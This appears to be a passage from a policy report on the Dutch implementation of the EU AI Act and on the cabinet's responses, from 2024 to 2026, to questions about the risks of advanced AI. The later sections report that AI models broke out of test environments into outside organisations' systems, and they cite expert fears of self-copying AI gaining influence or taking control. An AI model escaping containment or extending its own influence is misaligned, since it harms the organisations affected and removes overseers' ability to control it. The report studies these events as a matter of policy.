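The main dates, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* set out the changes, are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
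|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, education and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
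| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public bodies | 2 August 2030 |

### Ten supervisors

Aerdts sent parliament the long-delayed plan for national supervision (parliamentary paper 22 112, no. 4318) on the same day as the written answers. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) proposed ten supervisors and largely followed the advice of the AP and the RDI. Regulators would check the AI of companies they already oversee, and most of the remaining work would go to the AP.

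| Supervisor | Intended area |
|---|---|
| AP | Banned practices, transparency and most high-risk uses, including biometrics, education, recruitment, public benefits, policing, migration and elections |
| RDI | Radio equipment; critical infrastructure, with the transport inspectorate |
| Transport inspectorate (ILT) | Pleasure craft and cableways; critical infrastructure, with the RDI |
| Labour inspectorate (NLA) | Lifts, pressure equipment, and machines and protective equipment for professional use |
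| Food and product safety authority (NVWA) | Toys, gas appliances, and machines and protective equipment for consumers |
| Health inspectorate (IGJ) | Medical devices |
| Financial markets authority (AFM) and central bank (DNB) | Credit scoring, insurance premiums and transparency at financial firms; the AFM also covers manipulative AI there |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court, and the president of the Council of State's judicial division | AI used by their respective parts of the judiciary |

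The RDI would be the central contact point for the Commission and for anyone in the Netherlands with a question about supervision. Together with the AP, it would coordinate the ten supervisors so that they interpret the act in the same way, share expertise and can investigate jointly. Within the AP, AI supervision would be separate from privacy supervision and have equal status. One board member would be responsible for AI supervision, and the AP could not take decisions under the act without that member's consent. The cabinet did not explain what would happen if the two sides of the AP disagreed about the same system.

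The supervisors would also run a joint "sandbox", in which they advise developers on how to comply. It offers no computing power or data, and the supervisors cannot suspend any rules for participants.

All this requires a Dutch implementing law. The cabinet published a draft for consultation on 20 April. According to Conventus Law, the draft adds no national requirements to those of the act. Under the plan in a civil service memo attached to Aerdts's letter, the cabinet would discuss the bill around the summer, before it went to the Council of State for advice and then to parliament. Aerdts added the condition that the bill must first be fully funded, and the supervisors were still working out what their new tasks would cost. Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt* that the AP was still only the "intended" supervisor in mid-August.

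Aerdts wrote that the cabinet had accepted that the Dutch law would be late because it wanted to organise supervision carefully. She pointed out that the act's duties apply directly. But the supervisors get their formal task and powers under the act only when the Dutch law takes effect. Under the omnibus, they have until December 2027 for most high-risk systems, but the original bans have been in force since February 2025 and the transparency rules since August 2026.

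### Parliament's questions of June 2026

Five parties responded in June. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the right-wing party JA21 asked what each supervisor could and could not do until the law was ready, and who would decide when two of them claimed the same case. The CDA asked how a company or citizen would know where to go, and whether the AP could manage so much extra work. Security Management's *EU AI Act*, a trade magazine article, had said by contrast that the plan made it clearer which supervisor organisations should turn to. Both can be true, since a toy maker will already know the NVWA, while a hospital using AI for both diagnosis and recruitment will have to deal with two regulators.

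The VVD complained that Aerdts had described the division among ten supervisors without justifying it. The complaint is only partly fair, because the act makes existing regulators the default for products and financial firms, and a country needs reasons to depart from that. The party also asked whether the Commission could take the Netherlands to court for being late, and whether the whole country could legally become a sandbox.

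PRO, as GroenLinks-PvdA was now called, thought digital laws were repeatedly late and asked what "accepting the consequence" meant. It considered it unrealistic to expect the supervisors to do the work by shifting priorities within existing budgets. It also worried that the Commission would give in to American pressure when supervising the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Three months earlier, Aerdts had presented central supervision by the AI Office as a Dutch success. Her own party, D66, asked how ten regulators would apply one law uniformly and what the act would mean for universities that develop open-source AI.

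### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Software that ranks applicants for a municipality's vacancies is a high-risk use under the act, and the AP is the intended supervisor. The supplier has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but it may assess its own compliance, because biometrics is the only high-risk use listed in the act that can require an outside assessor.

The municipality has duties of its own. It must:

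- assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system, and report the result to the AP;
- appoint trained staff who can overrule the ranking;
- register its use of the system in a European database;
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months;
- inform applicants and the staff's representatives that it uses the system.

If the software first comes onto the market in January 2028, all of this applies immediately. If the supplier was already selling it in 2026, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change to its design, or from 2 August 2030 if it was meant for public bodies. A private employer could keep using the old software with no end date. If a general recruitment package is sold to both companies and municipalities, the supplier and the municipality may well disagree about whether it was "meant for" public bodies, so the municipality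 would do well to settle this in the contract.

Privacy law already requires an assessment of data protection risks and generally forbids leaving the decision to reject an applicant entirely to a computer. Software that claims to read applicants' emotions from video interviews would probably fall under the act's ban on emotion recognition at work, which is also in force. The AP is advising public bodies to practise the new rights assessment now, and in August 2026 it invited them to join a trial using the European reporting form.

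## Statements on the risks of advanced AI, 2024 to 2026

### Two judgements from 2024

In June 2024 Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD asked the cabinet about a letter from current and former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They had called the company reckless and complained of a lack of oversight. Dirk Beljaarts, the minister of Economic Affairs in the new Schoof cabinet, replied on 9 September, also on behalf of Szabó.

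In *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD)* (Rajkowski and Beljaarts, 2024), Beljaarts wrote that he recognised the risks in the employees' letter. He then discussed disinformation and growing inequality, the two risks Rajkowski had named. She had also asked what other dangers he saw, but he did not mention the employees' warning that people might lose control of autonomous AI systems, possibly resulting in human extinction.

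Rajkowski asked what the government could do before the AI Act's rules applied. Beljaarts pointed to existing privacy and equality law, the AP's algorithm unit and a voluntary pact for companies willing to comply early. The state could not act against something that was still legal. She also asked whether he would press the European Commission to seek more openness from OpenAI. He replied that the AI Office was already talking to developers about codes of practice and that the duties for their models would start in August 2025. He described the law correctly, but those duties did not yet cover what the employees were complaining about.

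In December the general and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV) addressed the danger that Beljaarts had left out. In *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*, they expected AI to strengthen almost every existing threat to the Netherlands by making hacking, sabotage and propaganda easier and cheaper. They attributed the danger to the people who use AI rather than to the technology itself.

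The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV judged that autonomous AI capable of taking control of people was not a threat to national security "for now". Some experts feared that people would leave more and more important decisions to AI, or that AI systems would try to extend their own influence. Such systems would be harder to control if they could survive on their own, copy themselves and change themselves. No system could do this at the time, although recent research had shown advanced models performing some of the relevant tasks. The three organisations thought it very unlikely that AI taking control of people would ever affect national security, but did not rule it out.

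The limits of the systems of 2024 were good evidence for "not yet" but weaker evidence for a forecast with no end date, especially since the services also thought that AI could help build better AI and so make exponential growth possible. In their introduction, they asserted even more confidently that AI would "certainly not" mean the end of humanity.

### The letter of August 2025

Van Marum and Vincent Karremans, by then the minister of Economic Affairs, signed the cabinet's letter of 21 August 2025 (parliamentary paper 26 643, no. 1383). The digital affairs committee had asked for a response to five scientific factsheets on digital autonomy. In the letter, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), they wrote that the cabinet was strongly committed to "safe and reliable AI development", which they said would make the Netherlands and the EU more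 autonomous.

Karremans and Van Marum worried mainly about dependence on other countries, which could use the Netherlands' access to AI to put pressure on it. American investors put 109 billion dollars into AI in 2024, compared with 19 billion in Europe, and by one estimate the United States had 74 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the EU 4 to 5 per cent. They favoured "minimal regulation" that protects people's rights while leaving room for innovation.

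They did not discuss loss of control. On the security risks of AI, they referred to an international AI strategy that officials were writing in response to a motion by Six Dijkstra. His party, NSC, had suggested such a strategy to Van Huffelen in February 2024. The strategy reached parliament on 3 July 2026, after Aerdts had taken over.

### Autonomous assistants and the Mythos model

On 6 February 2026, Zwinkels, of the CDA, sent the Interior Ministry questions about AI assistants that act on their own, for example by sending emails or making purchases for their users. She did so after the newspaper NRC quoted a description of one such assistant as a "disaster waiting to happen". Aerdts inherited the questions and answered them on 29 April.

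In *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026), Aerdts wrote that she shared the experts' concerns. Users could lose control of what an AI assistant did and where their data went, and it could become unclear who was responsible for the assistant's actions. An assistant with access to many apps could also expose its user to hacking and data leaks. Zwinkels had asked which risks were the most urgent and which uses the cabinet found acceptable. Aerdts did not rank the risks or give examples of acceptable uses. She wrote that a use should be lawful and proportionate, with clear responsibility and sufficient safeguards.

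She thought the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, transparency and systemic risk could all apply to these assistants, and noted that far-reaching autonomy could itself create systemic risks. But an assistant that manages someone's inbox is usually not a high-risk system, so for the user much depends on how well the model's developer does its work and how closely the AI Office checks it.

She advised people to be very cautious with experimental assistants such as OpenClaw and not to use them on systems with private or confidential data, as the AP had already warned in February. She said government bodies had to follow the 2025 position on generative AI, which also applies to autonomous assistants, and carry out an impact assessment before using them. A 2025 survey of government bodies had found no sign that they were using such assistants much.

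The next questions were about Mythos, a model from Anthropic, the American company behind Claude. Mythos can find weaknesses in software, and Anthropic had shared it with selected organisations so that they could fix their own software before attackers found the flaws. In April 2026 NRC reported that unauthorised people might have gained access to it. El Boujdaini, of D66, and Kathmann asked the cabinet about the dangers. Aerdts and Van Weel, the justice minister, replied on 1 June.

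In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd* (2026), Van Weel and Aerdts argued that the risk did not come from one model, because freely available models were catching up and much of what an AI system can do depends on the software around the model. They were more concerned about a general change in which attackers could find weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, leaving less time to repair them.

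The two members also asked whether governments should have access to Mythos to check their own systems. Van Weel and Aerdts advised restraint. Independent research suggested that less advanced models were often good enough, and access could make the state more dependent on a foreign company that set the conditions. The government could organise such checks without tying itself to one supplier.

Aerdts's later answers weakened the first of these arguments. On 30 June, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI* (Aerdts, 2026), she called models like Mythos a clear threat to Dutch cybersecurity and said someone would probably eventually use one against Dutch interests. In August she acknowledged that companies without access to the most advanced models might in time become less able to find and repair their own weaknesses. She still advised restraint because of the dependence.

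El Boujdaini and Kathmann had also asked about requiring developers to disclose more about security, incidents and misuse. Van Weel and Aerdts thought it was too early to add requirements, because the act's duties for general-purpose models had applied only since August 2025. They also wrote that nobody could yet judge conclusively whether those duties worked. It is reasonable to try a law before adding to it, but they did not say how long to wait.

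### "Smarter than humans"

The most direct question came from the V-100, a panel of citizens that the lower house invites to examine the government's annual accounts. According to Aerdts's *Beantwoording vragen V-100 over AI en de impact op toekomstige generaties* (2026), the panel asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than humans, and at what point it would stop AI development or regulate it further.

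Aerdts answered on 16 June, in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). She expected AI to become better than many people at more and more tasks, and its effects on the economy and society to grow "gradually but steadily". Since nobody could foresee exactly how, the cabinet was not preparing for one specific scenario. It would use the opportunities, reduce the risks, follow developments closely and base its decisions on the effects.

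She wrote in answer to the second question that AI development does not become illegal at any point. She pointed instead to the AI Act, which places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, identified partly by a computing threshold. She also noted that the EU can change the act's risk categories as the technology develops.

The computing threshold is the closest thing the EU AI Act has to a limit on development. A developer that crosses it may continue, but has to test its model and reduce the risks. The Commission can require a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but this would not prevent the company from developing it elsewhere.

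Aerdts did not really answer the first question. She described what the cabinet was already doing and promised to adjust it. Her reasons for not betting on one scenario are sound, but a government can prepare for several, and she did not name any, or any development that would lead the cabinet to change course. Waiting for effects before acting works best when they arrive slowly and can be reversed, but the panel was asking about effects that might arrive quickly and be irreversible.

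Aerdts also relied on past experience in her answer about work. Automation had not reduced total employment before, so the cabinet did not expect a lasting rise in unemployment. She added that higher productivity could even leave more money for social security. The cabinet would spend 100 million euros a year on lifelong learning from 2028. But earlier machines took over some tasks and made people better at the rest, while the panel had asked about AI that might leave people no such tasks. Aerdts acknowledged that much was uncertain and again promised to monitor developments.

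The panel also asked whether dependence on American AI companies made the government less willing or able to regulate them. She said it did not and cited the AI Act as proof.

### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

Dependence could also lead to a loss of access. On 12 June, four days before that letter, the United States made an export control decision, after which Anthropic suspended access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. Oualhadj and El Boujdaini, both of D66, asked Aerdts what this meant for the Netherlands.

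She replied on 31 August, after the restrictions had ended. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026), she confirmed that the cabinet had received no warning and that Europe had no model of comparable quality. She considered the immediate damage to Dutch companies small, because they could use other good models. The new Cybersecurity Act required organisations that relied on a foreign model to make their own plans for losing access to it. The cabinet would discuss its own analyses and any preparations with parliament only in confidence.

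The D66 members also asked about *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe becomes irrelevant by continuing its present AI policy. They asked whether Aerdts agreed that the summer of 2026 was the last realistic moment to change course. She shared the sense of urgency but thought precise predictions too uncertain, and the cabinet had no deadline of its own. She also maintained the cabinet's view that the market should pay in full for AI gigafactories, the very large computing centres the EU wants to build. The cabinet had told parliament in March that it had no room in the budget to take part in the European tender.

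Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, had wanted faster action, and during a debate on 25 June he asked for a council of ministers on AI and an emergency European summit. Aerdts turned down both five days later. AI was already on the agenda of the ministerial taskforce on future prosperity and the business climate, and of regular meetings in Brussels. Those are suitable places to discuss investment, but a taskforce on prosperity is not an obvious place to prepare for AI that people cannot control. Aerdts promised a letter after the summer on what AI meant for competitiveness and national security.

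By then, Dassen had set out Volt's ideas on how politics should steer AI in a paper published on 18 June. Aerdts replied on 25 September in a letter that 1848.nl, a site that follows Dutch politics, republished as *Reactie op de initiatiefnota 'Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI'* (2026). She agreed that AI's effects on the economy and society would only grow, and wanted to use its opportunities while keeping its effects under control.

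### The autumn of 2026

During the summer, AI developers disclosed that some of their models had broken out of closed test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. El Boujdaini and Zwinkels sent Aerdts questions about this on 19 August. In *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels* (Aerdts, 2026), she asked for more time because the events were very recent and the organisations concerned had to analyse them further. She replied on 5 October in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels* (Aerdts, 2026). According to a summary in Drimble's *Aerdts* (2026), she held AI developers responsible for safety incidents with their models.

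This is a sensible starting point, since the developers build the models and design the tests. But holding a company responsible does not settle who should notice such an incident or who can stop it while it is happening. Senator Nicolaï, of the Party for the Animals, had asked Aerdts and four ministers these questions on 25 September.

Nicolaï asked in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)* (Nicolaï, 2026) whether the incidents had led the government to revise the intelligence services' judgement of December 2024. The services had expected the threat to depend mostly on people with bad intentions. Nicolaï pointed out that the models had caused harm during legitimate tests, in ways their developers had not intended. He also saw a possible gap in a draft law on the intelligence services. The draft describes the AIVD's security work as investigating people and organisations, which could leave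 it unclear whom or what the AIVD would investigate if an AI system attacked Dutch infrastructure without anyone having told it to.

The 2024 assessment was about AI taking control of people, which is far more serious than breaking into a computer system, so the incidents do not refute it. But they undermine the idea that a security threat requires a person who means harm. Nicolaï's legal question would matter even if nobody believed in an AI takeover.

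The news also carried warnings of such a takeover. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, saying that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. EenVandaag's *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026) reported that colleagues responded by putting the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. This is an expert opinion rather than a measurement, but it differs greatly from the "certainly not" of the Dutch intelligence services.

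Chris Stoffer, leader of the Calvinist party SGP, asked the cabinet about these warnings on 10 September. Aerdts postponed her answer, explaining in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's* (2026) that several ministries had to agree on it. She answered on 26 October, also on behalf of the justice minister, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's* (Aerdts, 2026).

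Ministers normally have three weeks to answer written questions. On advanced AI they usually needed much longer:

| Subject | Sent | Answered | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees' warning | 10 June 2024 | 9 September 2024 | 91 |
| Autonomous assistants | 6 February 2026 | 29 April 2026 | 82 |
| Access to Mythos | 24 April 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 38 |
| AI smarter than humans | 4 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 12 |
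| Shutdown of Fable and Mythos | 17 June 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 75 |
| Models breaking into outside systems | 19 August 2026 | 5 October 2026 | 47 |
| Extinction warnings | 10 September 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 46 |

Summer holidays and a change of cabinet explain some of this. Still, El Boujdaini and Kathmann had asked to receive the Mythos answers before the 20 May parliamentary hearing on cybersecurity, and they received them twelve days after it.

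### A safety institute and the November vision

Parliament had been asking since 2023 for a body that could advise the government quickly on new AI. In September 2024 Beljaarts expected to report that autumn on what this body might look like. A year later Kathmann and Six Dijkstra proposed an independent AI council, and the lower house adopted their motion. The cabinet considered giving the task to a council for the digitalisation strategy, but then decided not to establish that council formally.

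By June 2026 the idea was to create an AI safety institute. Van Weel and Aerdts told parliament that the Digitale Doetank, working for several ministries, was studying the option of an independent institute like the British one and would continue until September. The Delta Institute, which was carrying out a separate plan for Dutch AI, was developing its own proposal for an institute that would inform politicians about AI's effects on society. Aerdts wrote that the national budget contained no money for that plan.

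Prime Minister Rob Jetten backed a Dutch safety institute in September. The cabinet published its AI vision on 6 November 2026, which included 120 million euros and a study of the institute, with advice due in December. Dassen criticised the cabinet for producing a "toothless tiger".

The criticism is fair in that the cabinet was still studying the idea three years after parliament's first request. However, money alone would not give an institute power over AI companies. The European Commission has the legal power to demand information about general-purpose models, so a Dutch institute would probably need companies to let it test theirs voluntarily. It could still give ministers their own source of technical advice. In June, Aerdts was still working out how the government could best secure such knowledge.
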